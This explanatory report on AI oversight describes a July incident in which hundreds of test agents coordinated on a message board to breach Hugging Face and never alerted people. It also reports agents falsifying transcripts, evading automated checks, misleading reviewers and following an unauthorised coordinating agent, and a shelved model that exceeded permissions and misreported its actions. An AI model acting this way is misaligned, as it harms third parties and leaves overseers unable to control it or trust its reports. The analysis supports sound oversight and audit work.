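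Scruples about the attack rarely kept agents from joining it. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% soon took part. One agent noted in its reasoning that the attack was out of scope, but then wrote: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

METR found no agent that alerted a person, and only three to six that considered it. Some of these reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. One agent found an exposed private key and called for urgent containment, but it addressed the call to the message board.

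If each of the 1,200 agents had had an independent 1% chance of alerting somebody, the chance of all of them staying silent would have been less than one in 100,000. Their silence must therefore have had shared causes. One may have been the lack of an obvious reporting channel, which a company can easily add. Another may have been that training had made them ready to help other agents, which is harder to fix. Either way, having many agents that can recognise wrongdoing is no substitute for an overseer that reports it.

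Human staff also missed the problem. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents using a message board during the same kind of test, and the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. After the agents caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, before the leaders of incident response understood how significant the message board was. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

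OpenAI argues that AI oversight would have done better. In preliminary experiments, the AI reviewer it offers to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that the company tested. OpenAI also says that the monitoring system it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI was testing its own systems and already knew what to look for. An overseer also has to avoid stopping harmless work, which a test on known attacks cannot measure. Alerts also help only if someone acts on them, and nobody acted on the alert of 27 June, although it arrived in time.

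### An investigation that relied on AI

Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. They could not read all of this in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. Sol produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could not closely check all of that either.

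Sol made errors that METR thinks a reasonable human researcher would mostly have avoided. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators then asked another Sol agent to review the case, but it made the account worse by suggesting that the first summary might have been too harsh, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

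Sol was also reviewing an attack that other copies of it had taken part in. METR did not notice Sol lying about what it had read, but is not confident that it would have detected such a lie. This matters most for one of the more reassuring findings, because it comes from Sol's scans. That finding is that the agents often tried to evade automated checks but rarely seemed to try to deceive people. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion from its own review, but presumably also relied on AI, since the review covered millions of runs.

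The investigators found some evidence that did not depend on Sol's claims. They compared their reconstructed timeline with 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. They traced 100 random messages to the agents that wrote them, to see how complete their record was. A scan reported that ten agents had thought about alerting people, and the investigators found that some of these were false positives. These checks support the main facts about who communicated and when, but they give much less support to Sol's account of why the agents acted as they did.

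Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, so the record was not fully reliable. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but larger falsifications might have been harder to detect.

METR says it could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI, and the same will be true of many future incidents. A model from another company would at least not have been reviewing copies of itself, but it might still have been biased in favour of the agents it read about.

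Human investigators can also come under pressure to please. OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation covered and could remove confidential information from the report. METR took no payment and stands by its conclusions, but it acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. This disclosure lets readers take the pressure into account, which they could not do if an overseer kept quiet about its incentives.

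### Agents that repair other models

The agents in the July incident policed each other badly, but other agents have been good at correcting faults in models when people could measure the fault. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and co-authors set agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to disguised harmful requests. For each problem, five agents had up to 48 hours to find a better way of training a small model. They had to improve its results on three to five safety tests without making it significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

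The agents reduced all ten problems, and the improvements carried over to tests the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. The improvements also mostly held up in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. But when agents worked on only one test, the improvements did not carry over, so a company that judged repairs by a single score could easily believe it had fixed a problem when it had not.

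On seven of the problems, the researchers also compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for two and a half years on average. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea for one problem. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

The comparison favoured the agents, which could try a method, look at its score and improve it, while the people submitted their ideas without seeing any results. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods for each problem, and the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both improved safety and passed the test for general ability, so the human baseline was weak. The people may also not have been the strongest researchers in the field. The researchers who ran the study treat the result as support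 for a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods and people refine them.

Copies of Opus 4.8 reviewed the agents' work, reading the code for each method before it ran and later confirming suspected cases of cheating. These reviewers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. The reviewers caught no cheating in the methods that the researchers reported. But the true rate could be higher, because the agents and their reviewers were the same model. The researchers also say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

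In a smaller experiment, a model helped to align a slightly more capable one, as a stepwise handover would require. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and needed only about 2,400 examples. The resulting model scored 65% on an audit covering the same ten problems, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which received Anthropic's full alignment training.

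This is evidence that an AI system can correct known faults in a more capable model, but there are good reasons not to read too much into it. The early version had already had some alignment training, the two models were only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Sonnet 5 was working to improve its score on the same kind of audit that the researchers used for the comparison. Nobody has tested whether the repairs survive extensive later training on other tasks.

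Unknown faults are harder, because agents have no score to improve until somebody builds a test. Chen Yueh-Han and co-authors also expect repairs to take longer when a fault appears only after days of work. The Hugging Face incident involved a fault of this kind. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they worked, and the attack depended on hundreds of agents working at once, so a short test of a single agent would probably have missed the fault.

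### What a safety case for an overseer would have to show

A safety case for an AI overseer would have to argue that people can rely on its verdicts about a specified kind of work even when they cannot check those verdicts. Bowkis and colleagues point out that an attempt to align a new model can fail in two ways. Researchers may know they have found no solution, in which case they can stop, or they may have a convincing solution with an error nobody has noticed. A safety case has to make the second failure unlikely, so a long list of problems the overseer has solved is not enough.

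A developer would need evidence that the overseer finds faults in work by agents as capable as those it will supervise, and that it judges them impartially. The developer could give the overseer the same faulty work several times, with and without the worker's explanation, sometimes saying that the work came from a copy of the overseer and sometimes that it came from another company's model. If the verdict changes, the overseer is responding to the explanation or the supposed source of the work. Sol would probably have failed such a test in July.

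The safety case would also have to show that the overseer reports serious problems to people. Developers could place it among agents that are breaking the rules and urging it to join them, give it a clear way to contact a person, and count how often it does so. They would also have to show that somebody will act on the report. In June, the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Since the incident, OpenAI has said that it expects its staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It is also working on a system to end tests automatically when nobody responds to an alert.

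Evidence about past failures should cover their causes as well as their symptoms. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators to establish whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour, whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's remedies address the cause. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months. If a company replaces its overseer with a new model every few months, the safety case for each overseer may be ready only shortly before the next one arrives.

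The safety case would have to cover the overseer's use inside the company from the start, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test. OpenAI accepts in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that safeguards must be stronger at every stage of training.

Finally, the overseer would have to stay within its authority. GPT-6.1 Astra, the model that OpenAI shelved, acted without permission and misreported what it did, though OpenAI tested it as a product and not as an overseer. In an ordinary worker, each of these faults might spoil one task, but in a manager or overseer they would undermine the whole arrangement. An overseer that exceeds its permissions decides for itself how much power it has, and if it also misreports its actions, the people who delegated that power may not find out in time to take it back.

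During its active periods, a single coordinating agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the message board, although nobody had given it any authority. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that came from it, either directly or through other agents. They may have taken its requests for legitimate instructions, because OpenAI trains its models to work together. A safety case would therefore have to show that an overseer can tell a person's authorisation from another agent's request, and that it does not pass on permissions it never had.

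OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that tests can detect when a model oversteps its authority, and that a company will sometimes act on the result. Tests are much less likely to detect a system like the one Clymer describes, which behaves well until it is in charge of creating its successor.

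## Whether people can keep a real check

If a dangerous system can pass its tests, people may still notice problems in its work, but only if they understand that work. Companies can promise that a person will approve every important step, but people can approve a step without understanding it. One manager may approve a training run after studying the plan for a week, and another after glancing at an agent's summary. The records of the two approvals would look the same, although only the first manager was likely to catch a mistake.

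Chan and colleagues define oversight of AI research as understanding the process and using that understanding to control it. A manager who can stop a project but doesn't understand it won't know when to stop it.

### From reading every change to managing by exception

Software companies have traditionally had a second engineer read each code change before accepting it. AI companies are now moving towards management by exception, in which automated checks cover everything and people look only at what the checks flag.

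Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, described this change in a July 2026 guide called "Steps of AI Adoption". As Bodkin and colleagues summarise it, companies on the third step rely on automatic reviews and on control over what goes into the agents, and people deal only with exceptions. On the fourth step, Claude starts most of the agents itself, and hundreds or thousands run while "you steer by intent and monitor by exception". Cherny wrote that Anthropic was on the third step and pushing towards the fourth. Neither step requires documentation that people can understand, or any check that they do understand it.

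According to Fortune (2026), Cherny had been managing a few hundred agents on the morning of a talk in June, and on some days he manages tens of thousands. A second Fortune article (2026) reports his claim that Claude Code now writes all of its own code and does its own security review.

Daniel Selsam, who has worked at OpenAI for almost five years, similarly warns in his *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026) that researchers are becoming less able, and less willing, to take real responsibility for work that models drive. He says he barely looks at raw code any more. Bodkin and colleagues also quote a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher known as roon, who wrote that staff have no real choice but to ask one copy of Astra to read what another has produced. As roon remembered it, people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

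These few people's statements do not establish how common the practice is, and Cherny has a product to promote. But he was recommending the change and Selsam was warning about it, so their agreement is some evidence that it is happening.

People can stop reading raw code without losing control. Chan and colleagues compare this change to the arrival of modern programming languages, which let developers write more complex programs that still behave roughly as intended. Few programmers now read the low-level instructions that compilers produce from their code, because compilers rarely make mistakes. Coding agents are much less reliable. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiments, agents failed about one request in twenty even when they attempted each request on its own. Agents also have to guess whatever a person leaves out of a request, whereas compilers translate precise instructions.

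Under management by exception, people review only the work that the checks flag, so they won't learn about mistakes the checks missed unless someone also reads a sample of the rest.

### Evidence that people check less and lose skill

Bodkin and colleagues measured human code review in 2,135 open-source AI projects belonging to 224 organisations. They compared the first three months of 2024, when they could detect no AI-written changes, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. Each quarter had 54,000 to 162,000 accepted changes. By the end, at least 17% of the changes showed signs of AI use, and the true share was probably higher because many contributors leave no trace of it.

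The share of changes that another person formally reviewed stayed at around 80% for changes with no detected AI use. It was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with signs of AI use, but the difference disappears when every contributor counts equally, so a small number of very active people probably account for it. For 42 accounts that submit changes in bulk with automation tools, the share fell from about half in early 2024 to less than 30%, or to about 40% if the comparison includes only projects that were active throughout.

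Reviewers also wrote far fewer comments per line of code. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for the others. Meanwhile the typical regular contributor was submitting 2.8 times as much code. Multiplying the two suggests that the total number of comments on one contributor's code stayed about the same or rose slightly, so reviewers seem to have spread a similar amount of attention over much more code. This estimate is rough because it combines a median with an average.

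Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, because a reviewer may read a change carefully and have nothing to say, or an automated reviewer may already have raised the obvious points. Open-source projects also differ from AI companies, which publish no comparable figures. The study is reasonable evidence that human review is becoming less thorough, but it cannot show how many more mistakes get through as a result.

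People may also become worse at reviewing. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin on developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Using AI did not make the developers significantly more efficient on average, and it impaired their grasp of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, which reviewers need. But the developers were learning something new, so the results apply more to the next generation of reviewers than to experts who already know the code.

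*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews decades of research on automation and argues that overseeing agents gradually makes people worse at it. Agents ask for permission often, and because nearly every request is harmless, people start approving them without reading, which is known as approval fatigue. People are also more likely to accept an answer if they see it before forming their own. Even experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passed its tests.

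The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, yet the operator has to step in only when something unusual has gone wrong. A human researcher who no longer runs AI experiments by hand might therefore be least prepared for the rare strange result that matters. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers often train models on human feedback, so careless approval could teach the next model that careless work is acceptable.

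Much of this evidence comes from older forms of automation, chatbots and essay writing, and some of it is preliminary. Nobody has followed a group of AI researchers for years to see whether they lose the ability to oversee agents. Mitchell and colleagues also think companies can slow the decline, for example by rotating people out of reviewing before their attention fades, training them to recognise fatigue, and building pauses into the agents' work at points where a person needs to think.

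### Measuring the gap

A company can have enough good reviewers and still not use them. Chan and colleagues therefore distinguish three quantities. Oversight demand is how much oversight the research needs. Oversight capacity is how much the company could provide with its experts, tools and time. Oversight achieved is how much it actually provides. The oversight gap is the difference between oversight demand and oversight achieved.

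Suppose a month of research needs 1,000 hours of careful review, and the staff have 600 hours available but spend only 300. The gap is 700 hours. Hiring more reviewers could supply 400 of those hours, but the other 300 are missing because the company isn't fully using its current staff. Real oversight is harder to measure, because an hour of review by someone who doesn't understand the work adds very little. OpenAI had some unused oversight capacity in June 2026, when its monitoring tool detected the agents' message board and staff let the test continue.

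AI can change all three quantities. It raises demand by producing more work and making each decision matter more. It can also raise capacity, because agents are easier to monitor than employees. If agents take over routine coding, researchers have more time for review, although they may instead spend that time making the models more capable.

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for following these changes. One is how researchers divide their time, which would show whether the hours AI saves go into checking. Another is how far companies use AI in high-stakes decisions. A third is a retrospective on defects, in which a company records who or what had reviewed the faulty work and how long each fault went unnoticed. They recommend reading the metrics together. If a company gives AI a larger part in important decisions while finding more defects in the agents' work, that is more worrying than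 either change alone.

They also suggest a more direct test, called oversight red-teaming, in which a company instructs an AI system to sabotage its research and sees whether the usual checks catch it. This measures whether the whole arrangement works, including the automated part, but not whether anybody understands the research. Bodkin and colleagues also object that nobody has said what value of metrics of this kind should make a company stop.

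### How a comprehension audit would work

Their own proposal is the comprehension audit, an oral examination for the people responsible for a piece of research. It resembles a thesis defence and has precedents in other industries, such as the examinations people must pass before they may operate a nuclear reactor. A comprehension audit has five main steps.

1. Independent auditors, ideally from outside the company, follow the research and choose a contribution, such as a change to the training method or an experiment and its conclusions. A contribution may include the work of hundreds of agents. The auditors choose some contributions at random and others because they are important or because people seem to have reviewed them very little.
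2. The auditors study the contribution without telling the people responsible. They then call a meeting at short notice, so that nobody has time to learn what they should have known already.
3. For up to about ninety minutes, the auditors ask what the contribution does, why the team designed it that way and how it can fail. The team may use software to find and display its work, but may not use AI to analyse it or to answer. No single person has to know everything, as long as somebody on the team can explain each important part.
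4. The auditors grade the answers according to what the team understood when it approved the work. The team can appeal to a review board, but any restrictions stay in place in the meantime.
5. If the team fails, the company pauses the contribution and every release that depends on it, including releases for internal use, until the team has shown that it understands the work. Repeated failures cost the whole unit its permission to release anything and oblige the company to withdraw the affected releases.

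To answer the questions, the team needs a deep understanding of the design, the software's behavior and the process the team followed, and good familiarity with the main findings and the analysis of results. It does not have to explain how a model's internal workings produce its behavior, because nobody in the industry can do that reliably.

In the earlier example, a researcher trained a model on easy examples first. An auditor might ask how the agents decided which examples were easy. If nobody on the team knew that the agents' sorting method also put short examples first, the team would fail. But if the researchers knew this and mistakenly thought it didn't matter, they could pass, because Bodkin and colleagues do not count errors of scientific judgement as failures to understand. An audit can therefore establish that somebody was in a position to notice a mistake, but not that there was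 no mistake.

Bodkin and colleagues don't want individuals to suffer for a failed audit, because companies could then blame employees for systems that management never gave them time to understand. They also expect people to answer more honestly if their careers are safe. They think the possibility of an audit will make people read more carefully, citing a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for decisions did more checking.

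### What audits could catch and what they would cost

If a share *f* of all contributions would fail, and auditors choose *n* of them at random, then

probability of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. Auditors would need 90 audits for the same chance if only 5% would fail. Seventeen audits every three months would therefore be a good way to discover that staff in general no longer understand their work.

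A random sample of 17 contributions would probably miss a single dangerous one, so the auditors would also have to examine the most important decisions every time. Passing all 17 audits is also weaker evidence than it seems, because even if one contribution in ten would fail, the chance of all 17 passing would be about 17% (0.9^17).

The meetings would take little time. Bodkin and colleagues plan a three-month trial of 22 audits, with two auditors working full-time. The trial would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting the time needed to train the auditors and give them access.

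The main difficulty is the time people would need to understand the work well enough to pass the audit. They would have very little of it in Anthropic's scenario, where each person answers for the work of 100 to 1,000 people. Good summaries and well-organised code might let one person understand the routine work of 100, but it is hard to see how anyone could deeply understand the work of 1,000. A strict audit would then limit speed, because the company could accept new work only as fast as its people could learn what that work did. Bodkin and colleagues would see this limit as the purpose of the audit, but a company racing a rival might choose lenient auditors to avoid it.

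No company has yet tried a comprehension audit, so the case for such audits is mostly theoretical. Two auditors may disagree about what counts as understanding, and the target in the proposed trial is 90% agreement. If the trial found few gaps, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work well or the auditors asked weak questions. A researcher in a survey that Bodkin and colleagues cite objected more generally to fixed limits, saying that the more concrete a limit is, the less it has to do with the danger of an intelligence explosion. Staff might learn to pass the audit without keeping the understanding they would need to notice something new.

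### When the AI knows more than the examiner

At present, the main threat to people's understanding of AI work is its volume. Bodkin and colleagues expect the amount of AI output to overwhelm people long before any of it is beyond an expert's understanding. That view is encouraging because a company can deal with volume by slowing down. A good engineer with enough time can still work out what an agent's code does.

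More time would not help people check the work if an agent designed a training method using mathematics that no person could follow. The team could not justify the design, and the auditors could not tell a correct explanation from a merely plausible one. They could ask another AI system to explain it, but then they would be relying on that system's honesty. A simplified explanation can also be true but leave out something important, as can happen when a doctor explains a treatment to a patient.

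People can sometimes understand enough to keep a check on AI work without following every step. If a proof checker has verified an argument, they only need to understand exactly what it proves. A team might likewise accept code it cannot fully explain if it understands what the code may access and what happens when it fails. This approach could let people keep control of well-defined components for quite a long time. It is less useful for judging whether the next model is safe, because there is no precise statement to prove and no component with clear boundaries.

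When a team can no longer pass the audit, the company has to stop, lower the standard or openly hand the judgement over to AI. Bodkin and colleagues would make it stop unless it had a strong safety case for relying on AI. Even if audits could not preserve human understanding forever, they could make it much harder for a company to hand over to AI without anybody noticing.

### Letting outsiders check

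Outsiders can check a company's reasoning as well as its research. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or any less capable Anthropic model automating research in any field. METR, which had access to some unpublished material, reviewed that part of the report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion.

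Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were badly framed. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to surveys like this. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the argument overlooked the danger that AI could speed up AI research substantially before it could automate all of it.

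METR still agreed that the risk was very low. Since the model's release, METR's own tests had indicated that it could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. The review is a good example of what outside checking can achieve, because METR judged the quality of the argument separately from the truth of its conclusion. But a lack of public reports would be much less reassuring about a model that the public could not use and that had spent months working inside the company.

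In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding independent evaluators with access like that of its employees, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Under the plan, according to Clubic's *Ce chercheur chez OpenAI est catégorique*, evaluators could examine how the companies train and deploy their models and publish any risks they find.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, from the newsletter thezvi, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether training encouraged models to undermine their developers, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether models have attempted it inside the company, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, partly to monitor training runs.

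The evaluators receive some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. thezvi considers the four organisations good choices but concludes that their access falls short of what Altman promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord that technology companies signed in September, and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. Anthropic also gave METR access for its November estimate, though with heavy redactions.

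Apollo's terms give it some independence. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal.

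Selsam doubts that more outside oversight and a slower pace will be enough. He argues that models are becoming so aware of their situation that people are losing the ability to test how they would behave unobserved. A model could do well on every measure of alignment because it recognises the tests. This is a serious objection to relying on behavioural tests, including Apollo's second question. The objection matters less for evidence about which behaviour the company rewarded in training, which is one reason evaluators need access to training records as well as the finished model. Neither company's pledge includes a test of whether its staff understand what they are building.

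### Fewer people who can say no

Companies also depend on their employees, who can refuse an order, object in a meeting, resign, or tell outsiders what is going on. Plans for oversight rarely mention this. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) reports that lawmakers from both parties responded, as did many of his peers. Clubic links the calls for caution from the heads of the AI companies to an Anthropic employee's revelations. Those executives were already under pressure over the Hugging Face attack, so it is hard to know how much difference Coxon made.

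An employee's warning is credible because the employee has seen the work. If AI systems do the work, fewer people can give such a warning. Suppose the leaders of a company want to hide a dangerous test result, and each person who knows about it has an independent 2% chance of telling an outsider. The chance that somebody speaks out is 87% if 100 people know, but only about 10% if five do. Real employees influence each other and share an interest in the company's success, so even 100 of them may stay silent. But a small group is easier to persuade, threaten or pay. Outside evaluators would also have fewer people to interview.

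Researchers can check their leaders by refusing to do the work, even if none of them speaks in public. Leaders who need hundreds of researchers to build a model cannot easily train it to serve a hidden purpose, such as favouring one politician, because many of the researchers would notice and some would refuse. Leaders who need only AI systems might not face this obstacle. Chan and colleagues warn that automation could leave decisions about dangerous capabilities to a handful of people, with few checks from inside or outside the company. This danger does not depend on misalignment, and AI systems that faithfully did whatever their commanders wanted would make it worse. An automated company would also be easier for a government or a new owner to seize, since a hostile workforce could no longer stop its work.

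Automation may lead a company to hire more people, at least for a time, because it makes each employee more productive. The company could assign the new staff to oversight, but under commercial pressure it may prefer to spend the money on computers.

### AI systems that refuse orders

Another reply is that AI systems could also take over this part of the employees' role. Developers could train them to refuse unlawful orders and to report serious wrongdoing to a board, an evaluator or a regulator. The systems would have no jobs to lose, and they would be present for every decision they helped carry out. If they refused reliably, commanding a million copies would give a leader no more power to break the law than commanding a thousand law-abiding people.

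The first difficulty is that the people who give the AI systems orders may also control how they are trained. They could train the systems not to refuse, or use an earlier model that never learned to. Companies sometimes remove refusals for good reasons. In July, for example, OpenAI switched off many safeguards to measure what its models could do. Requiring several people to approve any such change would help, but only if they were independent of the person asking for it.

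Copies of one model are also likely to refuse or obey together. If a leader finds a wording that one copy accepts, all of them may accept it. A group of 100 employees may include one person whom no argument persuades, while a company of copies may not. Leaders could also divide an unlawful plan into tasks that each look harmless. Human organisations have this problem too, although employees may piece the plan together by talking to each other.

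The agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack showed that recognising wrongdoing is not enough either. The law also leaves a lot undecided, particularly about new uses of AI, so a system that refused only clearly illegal orders would still carry out many harmful ones. If it instead refused whatever it considered wrong, it would sometimes be mistaken, and if its aims were misaligned, its refusals could serve those aims.

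Refusing orders seems to conflict with the requirement that an AI overseer accept correction and shutdown, but the conflict is smaller if refusal means only declining to take part. A system can decline to help with a plan and still let people switch it off or retrain it. Such a system cannot stop a determined leader from retraining it until it obeys, so someone else has to be able to see the retraining. Embedded evaluators could test whether the models working inside a company refuse unlawful orders, and repeat the test whenever the company changes the models. They would need proof that the company is using the model they tested, and the right to publish the result even if the company's leaders objected.
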